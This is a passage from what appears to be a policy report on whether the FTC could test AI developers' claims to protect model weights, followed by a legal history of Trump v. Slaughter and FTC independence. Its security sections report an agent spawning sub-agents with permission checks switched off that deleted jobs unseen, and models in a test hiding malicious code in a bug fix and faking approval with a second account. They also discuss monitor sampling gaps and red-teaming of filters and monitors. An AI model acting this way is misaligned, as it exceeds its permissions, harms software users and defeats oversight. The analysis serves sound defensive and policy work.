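These two figures measure different things. Accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI, that the model labels correctly. If a test contains equal numbers of AI and human texts, and the model correctly labels 53.2% of the AI texts and 95.8% of the human ones, its accuracy is the average of the two, 74.5%. The FTC press release nevertheless gave 53% as the tool's accuracy and credited it to "independent testing". The people who had built the model ran those tests, independently of Workado.

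The FTC also compared the tool to a coin toss, which is fair only for AI-written text. A coin would wrongly accuse half of all human writers, and the tool accuses fewer. This doesn't justify the claim of 98.3% accuracy, but a company that contested the case could point out the mistake. A technologist could have corrected the press release in a few minutes.

Workado's claim was testable for several reasons. It stated a number that everyone can agree on how to calculate. The testers knew who or what had written each text, so they could check the answers. They could run thousands of trials cheaply without harming anybody, and anyone could download the model and repeat the work. A developer that advertised a filter as blocking 98% of dangerous requests would be making a similar claim, though people would argue about which requests belonged in the test.

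A claim that model weights are safe from skilled thieves has almost none of these features, because nobody has a representative sample of attackers, and attackers change their methods when one fails.

The FTC could challenge Workado's claim without knowing the tool's true accuracy. It charged that the claim was false or that Workado lacked substantiation for it, and the second charge depends only on what the company knew when it made the claim. Workado had relied on results for academic text to advertise a product for other kinds of writing. The FTC could similarly ask a frontier developer which tests support its claim about protecting its model weights, and whether the testers resembled the attackers mentioned in the claim. If the developer claimed to stop skilled attackers but had tested its security only against amateurs, a lawyer could see the mismatch.

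The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for future claims about such tools. Workado must keep its test data, its reasons for choosing that data, and records of how it kept training material out of the tests. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require independent testing, but it refused, saying the order already dealt adequately with the conduct. The FTC would therefore have to judge any new tests from Workado's records.

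### Orders and assessors

The FTC has to describe a company's duties precisely if it wants to enforce them. It learned this in a data-security case against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory that refused to settle. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable security programme, but in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the order because it did not tell the company to stop any specific practice and its standard was too vague to enforce.

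Since *LabMD v. FTC*, consent orders have become more specific and more closely matched to the failures in each complaint, according to an Atlantic Council study of 47 FTC cyber cases. They still include some general duties, because an order usually lasts 20 years and a list of today's tools would soon be out of date. The ruling makes technologists more valuable at the end of a case, because an order to "protect the weights" might be enforceable only if it names the machines that hold copies and states who may log in to them. The FTC can end an order early, as it did when it set aside the one against Rytr, an AI writing service.

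The FTC relies on outside assessors for the technical work of checking compliance. GoDaddy must hire an outside firm to review its security programme at the start and then every two years for 20 years. It must also cooperate with the assessor, and a senior executive must certify compliance every year, according to the FTC. This gives a small agency skilled inspections that it does not have to staff or pay for.

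The company pays the assessor, so an assessor that writes a harsh review may lose the next contract. It may also hope to sell the company other services. The FTC can demand the underlying records and question the assessor's work, but it needs its own experts to tell a thorough review from a superficial one. Assessors also start work only after a settlement, so they can produce evidence for a second case against a developer but cannot help the FTC prove its first.

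### Money

The FTC also has the most financial leverage in that second case. A company that violates a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation, whereas a first deception under Section 5 normally carries none. Verkada, a security camera company, paid $2.95 million in its first case, but the FTC had also accused it of breaking a law on commercial email.

Refunds have also become harder to get. For about forty years, the FTC obtained most of its refunds in fraud cases by suing directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this section does not let courts award money. The FTC has asked Congress to restore the power.

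The agency can still seek refunds in court if a company has broken a specific FTC rule, but a false claim about model weights would probably not break one. The FTC would then have to win an administrative order, wait for any appeals to finish, and file a second lawsuit. According to the FTC, it would have to show in that lawsuit that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that sincerely and reasonably believed its false claim could therefore break the law without owing its customers anything. The software company Intuit is also challenging the constitutionality of the FTC's administrative trials, and a win for Intuit could close this route entirely.

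The FTC Office of Inspector General notes that the FTC must also quantify customers' losses, which isn't always possible. Nomad's users could count the assets they had lost, but a business that paid for an AI model and received a working one would struggle to say what it lost when someone copied the weights. Even in Nomad's case, the proposed order announced in December 2025 only requires the company to return money it has recovered, which is far less than the total loss.

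### The record in data-security cases

The FTC has brought more than 90 data-security cases, nearly all of them with a small technical staff. It could do so because companies keep making the same mistakes, so its lawyers can reuse most of their questions from one case to the next. The FTC alleged that Verkada did not require strong passwords or encrypt customer data adequately, and a hacker watched live video from more than 150,000 cameras. It alleged that Blackbaud, which stored data for other organisations, failed to separate its databases or use multi-factor authentication properly, and an intruder went unnoticed for three months.

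These cases are good evidence that the FTC can prove basic safeguards are missing, at least well enough to make a company settle. A case against a frontier developer that let administrators reach its weights with only a password would be similar to these. But the FTC would find little by asking its usual questions if a developer had all the ordinary safeguards and had only exaggerated which attackers they could stop.

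## What would it take to judge a claim to resist state-level attackers?

To judge such a claim, the FTC would need specialists in several kinds of security, a way to test the developer's live systems, and information about hacking methods that governments keep secret. It can compel documents and probably employs people who understand many of them, but there is no public sign that it has the rest of what it would need. It has also had no reason to try, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not claim in their current frameworks that they can already keep a determined government away from their model weights.

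### RAND's five security levels

Specialists usually describe the protection of model weights with a scale that RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). The scale sorts attackers by skill and resources, and defines each security level (SL) by the strongest attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
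| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how badly a government wants the weights. The strongest attacker on the scale is comparable to about 1,000 people whose skills in hacking, spying and physical operations are years ahead of anything publicly known. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of requirements for reaching the top level, defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" these operations, so even SL5 does not guarantee that such an attacker would fail.

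The scale comes with a list of 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. The researchers estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker. An examiner could use the list as a checklist, though an attacker with skills years ahead of public knowledge may have a method that isn't on it.

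In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapted the scale to the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. Someone can give away a technique in a short conversation, but stealing the weights requires copying very large files. A developer's promise to protect its "AI secrets" from foreign governments would therefore be much harder to keep than a promise to protect only its weights.

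### What developers claim now

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the attackers that its main protections, called ASL-3, are not meant to stop. They include state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company. They also include about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from zero-days, which are software flaws the maker does not yet know about.

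Anthropic also excludes "sophisticated insiders," a phrase that could mislead a customer. The company applies it to anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer of average ability with the right permissions therefore counts as sophisticated, and the claim to resist "unsophisticated insiders" covers only people who would first have to get around the access rules.

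Anthropic used to tie its own plans more closely to fixed security requirements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that under the older policy, each level of AI capability called for corresponding safety and security measures. Since February 2026, the company has instead put its most demanding security goals in its recommendations for the whole industry.

The security section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* consists mostly of process and level claims. OpenAI writes that it encrypts weights, requires several people to approve access, keeps detailed logs and holds ISO 27001 certification. It does not name a class of attacker that these measures should stop. The FTC could verify all of them without learning whether a foreign intelligence agency could steal the weights, but OpenAI does not promise in that section that the weights are safe from such an agency.

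Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels for models that reach dangerous capabilities. For misuse risks, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the level is a new "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. Google can skip the recommended level if it judges its security adequate for another reason, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. To check that comparison, the FTC would have to know how well Google's competitors protect their weights. Even if Google's security matched theirs, a government could still steal its weights easily if the competitors' security were weak.

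### How far developers are from the top levels

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's review of the company's report, says Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop state attackers who use new zero-day methods. This is strong evidence about Anthropic, which gains nothing by admitting a weakness, but weaker evidence about other developers, whose systems Anthropic cannot inspect. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, noted that developers' current security levels are not public and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops.

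The RAND researchers concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Nevo has since proposed a national effort to get there, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. Its first version has 43 requirements and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan for these years in advance.

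Anthropic has begun to explore this kind of security. In May 2026 it doubted that it could feasibly run its work on isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical security those environments would also need.

A developer may still claim before long that it can resist governments. The cases in which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends SL4 include AI that can automate the work of large research teams, which the company thinks could arrive as early as 2027. Governments and banks that buy such systems will probably ask whether a foreign state can steal them, and a salesperson who answers "no" has made an outcome claim.

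### What an examiner would have to establish

Suppose a developer tells its customers, "State-sponsored hackers cannot steal our model weights." The table lists what an examiner would have to find out to judge this claim, and whether the FTC appears able to do so.

| Question | Skill | Access | Does the FTC have them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the copies? | Cloud engineering | Inventories from the developer and its cloud providers | Probably |
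| Who and what can reach them? | Managing logins and permissions | Account lists, approval records, configuration files | Probably |
| Could an attacker get in through hardware or a supplier? | Chip, firmware and data-centre security | Buildings, equipment, suppliers' records | No public sign of the skill; only some of the access |
| Could a state recruit an insider? | Counter-intelligence | Vetting records and interviews | It can get the access; no public sign of the skill |
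| Would the developer notice a theft? | Hunting for hidden intruders | Raw logs, alert rules, incident reports | Partly |
| What happens in a realistic attack? | Imitating state hackers | Live systems, with the developer's permission | No public sign of either |

The "probably" ratings are based on the FTC's past cases, because the agency does not publish a list of its technologists' skills. It has examined inventories, logins and monitoring in many ordinary data-security cases. Those areas make up about half of the table, but a developer's claim to resist state-level attackers is false if an attacker can get through a weakness in any area listed.

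Even finding every copy of a model takes work. In February 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and three cloud platforms, and ran other versions for the US government in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. An examiner who inspected only the developer's own machines would miss most of them. The examiner could not simply trust the developer's list either, because such lists can be incomplete. GoDaddy's main inventory, for example, left out most of its devices.

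A list of authorised employees would also be incomplete, because AI agents can act on a company's systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor these agents, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Nobody was trying to steal weights, but an examiner would want to know whether an intruder could have given the agent the same task.

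Hardware matters because many controls depend on equipment working as the developer believes. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave its sensitive networks. Its weights take up several terabytes, so a low limit slows copying and gives the security team time to notice. Copying two terabytes would take almost two days at a hypothetical limit of 100 megabits per second, and about six months at one megabit per second. The limit would not stop someone who carried out a storage drive or tampered with the device that enforces it. An examiner would therefore have to visit the data centre and look into who made, delivered and maintains the equipment. Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres only in October 2026, as it expanded its own data centres.

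A government can also bribe, threaten or plant an employee. Requiring a second person to approve access stops one corrupt engineer but not two who cooperate, and it may not stop an administrator who can change the rule. Anthropic recommends that controls for the most advanced models eventually work even against a company's chief executive and its most privileged engineers. The FTC could read a developer's vetting policy and interview its staff, but it would need people who have worked in counter-intelligence to judge whether the vetting would catch a trained agent.

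Detection is hard to judge from records alone, because an empty log may mean that nothing happened or that nobody was recording. The Next Web reported that when Anthropic accidentally left its bioweapon filters off for contractors, the same setting switched off the logging. An examiner would have to test whether the logs record what they should, for example by using decoy files. In 2024 Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights that would trigger an alarm if anyone touched them, so an authorised tester could open such a file and time the security team's response.

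An examiner would also ask how much of the activity the developer checks. Anthropic's monitors for misbehaving AI review all of some kinds of internal traffic but only 0.2% of others. If an intruder's actions produced 100 records and a monitor checked a random 0.2% of all records, the chance that it would check even one of the intruder's would be about 18%, and it would still have to identify that record as suspicious. Monitors meant to catch thieves may check far more, but the examiner needs the figure before giving the developer credit for having a monitor.

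The most direct evidence comes from exercises in which skilled people try to steal the model's weights, but failed attempts prove little. Even if ten independent teams all failed, the usual statistical test could not rule out a one-in-four chance that another such team would succeed. A government can also keep trying for years, while testers' contracts end on a set date and limit what they may break.

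Even small exercises of this kind can find weaknesses. One person from the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. But that exercise tested monitoring rather than whether an attacker could steal weights, and it needed Anthropic's cooperation, which the FTC may not be able to compel.

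### Secret intelligence and cleared staff

Someone who could do everything in the table would also need to know what state hackers can do now. Public reports cover old operations, because governments don't disclose the flaws they are currently exploiting. If the strongest attackers are years ahead of public knowledge, an exercise based on that knowledge only shows whether a developer can resist weaker ones.

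Intelligence agencies know more, and may know, for example, that a foreign service can break into a brand of network equipment and that the developer uses it. To receive that information, FTC staff would need security clearances, secure rooms and computers, and an agency willing to share it. The FTC may have a few cleared employees, but there is no public sign that it has cleared specialists who could apply such intelligence to an AI company's systems.

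An FTC examiner would presumably also need a clearance to inspect how Amazon's classified clouds protect their copies of Claude. Every user of Claude in those clouds needs at least a Secret clearance and must work from an approved network.

Secret evidence would also be hard to use in a lawsuit. The developer would want to see the evidence against it, and an intelligence agency might rather see the case dropped than reveal what it knows about a foreign hacking method. The FTC could use the intelligence as a lead and prove the weakness from the developer's own records, but only if those records showed it.

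If the developer has never seen secret intelligence about state hackers either, it may have no good basis for saying that it can stop them. This could help the FTC argue that the claim lacked substantiation.

### How a true claim can become false

A claim about which attackers a developer can resist may become false even if the developer's systems don't change. Large software systems contain flaws that nobody has found. Suppose in January only a few governments have the skill to find the flaws in a developer's network and combine them into an attack. The developer can truthfully say that criminal groups cannot steal its weights. If in June a new AI model lets a criminal group find the same flaws in a week, the claim is no longer true.

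There is already some evidence of this. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, states that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The company found that AI had closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. In February, it had listed the attackers it could not stop, including about ten non-state groups. If AI gives hundreds of groups the same abilities, either that exclusion now covers all of them or the claim to stop most groups has become less true.

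In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran one challenge 122 times with several AI models, after removing their normal safeguards and giving them internet access. In ten runs a model acted against real targets without human help, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to fake approval of the change. A developer that relies on open-source software is exposed to this kind of attack through its suppliers, however well it guards its own network.

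Newer models are likely to be better at this. Anthropic said Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was adding security controls because a coming model was approaching the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, so security does not have to get worse, but a developer that doesn't improve its defenses will become easier to attack.

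The FTC would therefore need to date every finding. Defences that were good enough when a six-month investigation began may not be good enough when it ends. The developer may also have had sound evidence when it first published the claim. But if it leaves the claim on its website for another year, it is still making that claim to new customers, and the FTC could ask whether the old tests still support it.

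### How much staff time would it take?

The following calculation is illustrative, since the FTC has never published an estimate for such an examination. Suppose it needs four specialists for six months:

4 people × 0.5 years = 2 person-years

Examining one developer would take two person-years, or 9% of a year's work for an office of 22 technologists. Examining five would take 10 person-years, or 45%. But 22 was the FTC's target in 2023, not its current headcount. With about 10 technologists, the last number the FTC made public, one examination would take 20% of the office's year and five would take all of it.

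The percentages understate the difficulty of the task because they are calculated as if any technologist could do it. An office of 22 split evenly among the FTC's seven fields would have about three people in data security, fewer than the four that one examination needs.

The FTC could pay for one examination. At the average cost per employee in its 2027 budget request, 10 person-years would cost $2.4 million, or 0.6% of the agency's 2026 appropriation. Specialists who can imitate state hackers would cost more, but the FTC could pay even several times the average. It would have more trouble finding such specialists who have no ties to the developers.

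Each review after the first would take the FTC less work, because developers use similar cloud services and the team could reuse its questions. AI could also save time. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its own bioweapon filters, and it matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months. But breaking through a filter is a much narrower task than breaking into a company, so it is too early to assume that AI would save as much time in an FTC review.

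### Could the FTC keep the evidence safe?

An examiner's file on a frontier developer would be valuable to state-level attackers. It would show where copies of the model weights are, who can approve access, and which weaknesses the developer has yet to fix. Anthropic removed some such details from its August 2026 report, including caveats about six of its ten main controls on weight security. Since July, Anthropic has also required itself to share its fully unredacted risk reports with only at least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff.

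The FTC has lost three of the people who would protect such a file. Its deputy chief information officer, its deputy chief information security officer and the person who led its information system audits all left in 2025, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General. Two of them were also filling a second role, so their departures left five roles empty. The inspector general described these roles as critical to cybersecurity and audit oversight. The agency has since spread the work among other staff, trained them to cover for each other, and improved its login controls and phishing exercises.

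Leaks are a separate problem. The FTC's inspector general has a "watch list" of issues that need attention but are not yet serious management challenges, and it includes the protection of nonpublic information, such as draft cases and confidential business data. Suspected leaks surged in 2024 and early 2025, then subsided by spring 2025. The FTC had already tightened its rules after a surge in 2021, and the inspector general has now announced a new audit of its controls.

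None of this shows that hackers have stolen case files from the FTC. But the agency would be asking a developer for records that describe the developer's security weaknesses, and it would have to protect them from the same state-level attackers. If no frontier developer can keep those attackers out, the FTC almost certainly can't. It could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive records at the developer's offices and keeping only the pages it needs as evidence. But the developer would then control much of what the investigators saw, and they would have less to show a judge.

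### Asking for the developer's evidence instead

The FTC could avoid most of these problems by demanding the developer's tests, risk assessments and expert opinions instead of testing the security itself. It could then argue, as it did against Workado, that the claim lacked substantiation. If the developer has no such evidence, the FTC does not need to know whether a foreign government could steal the weights.

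This would work well against a careless claim. Suppose a sales brochure promised protection against foreign governments while the same company's risk report excluded them. A lawyer could prove the contradiction from those two documents, without an engineer. The FTC could also demand the passages that developers remove from their public reports. If the caveats Anthropic removed contradicted something it had told customers, an FTC lawyer could discover a contradiction that an outside researcher could not.

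The FTC could disprove a broad claim when it depends on a simple fact. A developer that keeps its model weights on a researcher's ordinary laptop is not protecting them from a state, whatever its other defences. The FTC can also disprove process claims from logs and configuration files, and one false process claim may be enough to disprove the outcome claim that depends on it. The FTC therefore has a much better chance of exposing a false claim than of confirming a true one.

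The approach fails when the developer has serious evidence that may still be inadequate. For example, a developer might hire former intelligence officers who attack its systems for four months without reaching the weights. A lawyer can confirm that the test took place, when it ended and which systems it left out. But the FTC must also decide whether experts would consider the test enough to support a claim about state hackers, and there is little settled practice. The *SL5 Standard* is still in its first version and deals mainly with long-term planning. The developer's expert will testify that the testers were as good as a foreign intelligence service. To contradict that, the FTC needs a witness who knows how good such services are.

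## Why can the president now dismiss FTC commissioners at will?

The president can dismiss FTC commissioners for any reason or none because six Supreme Court justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that the Constitution does not let Congress protect them from dismissal. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had upheld this protection. The Court left the FTC's other safeguards in place, including seven-year terms and the limit on commissioners from one party, but several of them depended on protection from dismissal.

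### The 1914 removal clause

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it wanted a commission whose policy would not change with each president, so it allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" (malfeasance means wrongdoing in the job). The president could dismiss a commissioner for taking bribes, but not for voting against a case that the White House wanted. Congress had used the same words in 1887 for the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways.

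Presidents could steer the agency even with the clause in place. In recent decades a new president could name a new chair immediately, and the old chair customarily resigned, which opened a seat. The clause mainly protected commissioners who disagreed with the president. Members of the other party could stay in office, and the president's own appointees could refuse a White House request without losing their jobs.

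### Myers and Humphrey's Executor

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president and requires the Senate's consent for senior appointments. Apart from impeachment by Congress, it contains no rule about dismissing officials.

The Supreme Court tried to fill that gap in *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, ruled for the government. He reasoned that presidents cannot carry out the laws alone, so they must be able to remove assistants they can no longer take responsibility for. The case concerned only the Senate's veto over dismissals, but Taft's reasoning also cast doubt on laws that limited a president's grounds for dismissing officials.

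In 1933 President Roosevelt wanted to replace William Humphrey, a conservative Republican on the FTC who had called the agency "an instrument of oppression". When Humphrey refused to resign, Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for back pay in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

The Court ruled unanimously for the estate. Justice George Sutherland wrote that *Myers* covered "purely executive" officers such as postmasters, whereas the FTC exercised no part of the executive power. He reasoned that the FTC helped the legislature when it investigated an industry for Congress, and the judiciary when it advised a court on antitrust remedies. When it charged companies with unfair methods of competition and judged those charges, it acted partly like a legislature, by filling in the details of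 a general standard, and partly like a court. He called these functions "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and concluded that the commissioners answered to Congress and the courts rather than to the president.

The classification was the weak part of his opinion. An agency that investigates companies and brings charges against them does much the same work as a prosecutor, and federal prosecutors belong to the executive branch. But Sutherland also made a practical point that does not depend on the classification. He wrote that someone who holds office only at another person's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" against that person's will. In 2026 the Court rejected his constitutional theory without showing that this practical point was wrong.

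### How later cases narrowed the 1935 ruling

Congress created dozens of commissions on the FTC's model, and for decades the Court accepted them. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) it even upheld similar protection from dismissal for an independent prosecutor who investigated senior officials. The Court left the FTC commissioners' protection in place, but in a footnote it gave up Sutherland's reason for it, conceding that the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as executive, "at least to some degree".

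The Court then struck down removal limits at three other bodies:

- *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned a board that oversees auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could remove the board's members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove the SEC's commissioners only for cause. The Court rejected this double layer.
- *Seila Law* (2020) concerned the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single protected director instead of a commission.
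- *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same reasoning to the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

None of these cases fully overturned the 1935 precedent, as Ballotpedia notes of the last two. The FTC had five members and one layer of protection from removal, so it still fitted the old rule. In *Seila Law*, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the consumer bureau's structure by making it a multimember agency. But he also described the remaining exception as one for expert commissions without substantial executive power, and by 2020 few lawyers would have described the FTC that way.

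### The dismissals and the lawsuit

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic commissioners and two Republicans. He made Andrew Ferguson chairman, and Lina Khan resigned a few weeks later, which left two members from each party. The Senate was considering Trump's nominee for the empty seat, so Republicans were about to gain a majority without Trump dismissing anyone.

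On 18 March Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He had nominated Slaughter himself in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution allowed him to remove them. He accused neither of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

Slaughter and Bedoya sued on 27 March. Bedoya later resigned, so the district court dismissed his claims as moot. On 17 July Judge Loren AliKhan ruled for Slaughter and ordered the government not to interfere with her work. On 2 September an appeals court voted two to one against suspending that order. The lower courts had little choice but to follow *Humphrey's Executor*, because it concerned the same agency and the same clause, and only the Supreme Court can overrule its own precedents.

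The Supreme Court's earlier actions had suggested that it would side with Trump. In May 2025 it temporarily let his dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board stand because it judged that the board probably exercised considerable executive power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On 22 September, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), the Court suspended Slaughter's reinstatement and agreed to hear her case before the appeals court had finished considering it. At the argument on 8 December, Roberts called the 1935 precedent "just a dried husk". The Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three the following June.

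The ruling affects many agencies besides the FTC. Trump has also dismissed Democratic members of agencies that handle workplace discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Congressional Research Service counts lawsuits by members of at least eight agencies and expects the heads of dozens of agencies to have lost their protection against dismissal at will.

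### Roberts's argument and Sotomayor's objections

Writing for the Supreme Court, Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of the executive power to one person. After independence, most states had governors who could act only with a council's consent. Roberts wrote that the framers chose a single president so that voters would know whom to blame. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, agreed that there is one president but replied that this does not settle what the president's power includes. Parliament often limited the English Crown's power to dismiss officers, and some states gave their governors the executive power but still restricted dismissals.

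Roberts argued that the power must include dismissal at will, because otherwise subordinates could use the president's authority against the president's wishes. Sotomayor answered that the Constitution already makes presidents share control over their subordinates, since Congress creates the offices and the Senate must consent to senior appointments. She also cited Alexander Hamilton, who wrote while arguing for ratification that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts suggested that "displace" might have meant "replace", and noted that by 1793 Hamilton was describing removal as part of the president's power. Hamilton may have changed his mind, in which case his views are weak evidence for either side.

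The two justices disagreed most sharply about a 1789 debate in the First Congress, when House members argued over who could dismiss the head of the new foreign affairs department. Some thought the Senate had to agree. James Madison argued that dismissal belonged to the president and that Congress had no right "to diminish or modify" the power. The House adopted wording that assumed the president could act alone, which Roberts took as a settled reading of the Constitution. He reasoned that if the power comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict the president's power to pardon.

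Sotomayor objected that the House had voted only on whether the Senate needed to agree to a dismissal. No version of the bill stopped Congress from limiting the grounds for dismissal. She quoted Saikrishna Prakash, a scholar generally sympathetic to presidential power, who concluded in 2006 that the 1789 decision did not endorse the view that Congress lacked that authority. Roberts relied on a later article that Prakash co-wrote. Sotomayor's account of the House vote is better. Roberts can still argue that his conclusion follows from Madison's reasoning, but the First Congress did not explicitly adopt it.

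Roberts's argument was stronger when he turned to the FTC's work. He noted that the agency writes binding rules, investigates companies, judges them in its own proceedings and sues them in federal court, sometimes for billions of dollars. An agency that enforces a law against private parties, he wrote, exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". Sotomayor replied that the FTC of 1935 could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions. If the powers added since then were the problem, she wrote, the Court could have struck them down and kept the commissioners' protection from dismissal. She did not dispute that the FTC exercises some executive power, but argued that Congress could protect its members anyway. A deception case against an AI developer would use the investigation and enforcement powers that Roberts listed.

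A wrong precedent can still be worth keeping if people have relied on it. Roberts found the 1935 decision badly reasoned, inconsistent with later cases and hard to apply. He dismissed Congress's reliance on it because, in his view, the power Congress relied on belonged to the president. Sotomayor pointed out that Congress had applied the rule for 90 years without much trouble, and that the Court had needed to revisit it for a multimember commission only once, in 1958. She blamed the recent confusion in the lower courts on the Supreme Court's own emergency orders.

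These arguments reflected a disagreement about what independence achieves. Roberts wrote that agencies shielded from the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more obedient to Congress. He quoted a 2001 article that Kagan published before she joined the Court to support this. If the president controls an agency, voters can at least punish the president for what it does. Sotomayor valued accountability too, but thought presidents already had plenty of influence through the budget and their choice of chair. She wanted some decisions to depend on evidence and law rather than on who had the president's favour.

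Roberts's argument about accountability applies better to public decisions, such as a new rule, than to FTC investigations. Most investigations are confidential and end without a case. Voters cannot blame a president for stopping an inquiry into a developer's security claims if they never learn it existed.

### Gorsuch's warning

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined Roberts's opinion but wrote separately about its consequences. Congress has given commissions like the FTC the power to make rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law. Gorsuch argued that it might never have given them so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. He worried about presidents combining these powers. For example, a company that has displeased the White House might survive an inquiry by the communications regulator and then face an FTC rule that bans one of its longstanding practices.

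Gorsuch doubted that Congress could easily take the powers back. Congress had granted them by simple majorities, but any president would probably veto a bill to withdraw them, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. He therefore wanted the Court to stop Congress from handing over its lawmaking power and to send more disputes to independent judges and juries.

No other justice joined him. If his view prevailed, the president would control less, but the FTC could also do less. A deception case would probably be safer than most of the FTC's work, because courts have long decided whether sellers' statements were false. A broad rule on AI security, based on the word "unfair", would be much more open to legal challenge.

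### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court upheld a law that lets the president dismiss governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, only "for cause". Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before she took office. She was the first governor any president had tried to dismiss in the bank's 111 years. The Court decided by five votes to four and kept Cook in office while her lawsuit continued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

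Roberts also wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which used history to distinguish the Federal Reserve from the FTC. He traced the Federal Reserve back to the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and private shareholders largely controlled. At the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, the president could appoint and remove only five of the 25 directors. The founding generation therefore accepted that politicians should not control monetary policy. Unlike the FTC, the Federal Reserve also sets its own budget and works through regional banks that private banks own.

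The Court ruled for Cook because Trump had not explained the evidence to her or given her a proper chance to answer it. He could still try to dismiss her after doing both. But Roberts added that a valid cause must be substantial and not a pretext for finding a "more congenial" replacement.

Several justices doubted that the Court could draw this line between the Federal Reserve and other agencies. In May 2025 an unsigned order had already set the Federal Reserve apart as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". Kagan replied that its independence rests on the same foundations as that of other agencies, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). Sotomayor joined the majority in Cook's case, but asked in Slaughter's why only agencies that influence monetary policy should benefit from the exception. She noted that the Federal Reserve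 can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, a power that the early banks lacked. The law firm Jones Day (2026) also thinks it is unsettled how much executive power the Federal Reserve can exercise while its governors keep their protection.

The history gives Roberts a good reason to treat setting interest rates as special, but a weaker reason to protect the same governors when they penalise private banks. If enforcing the law against private parties is always executive work, as he wrote in Slaughter's case, then the Federal Reserve does some executive work too.

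In Cook's case, Roberts also wrote that if any alleged misstep could be used as a pretext for dismissal, the threat would weigh on governors as they decided "what to say and how to vote". FTC commissioners face even more pressure, because the president no longer needs a pretext to dismiss them.

### Reactions to the decision

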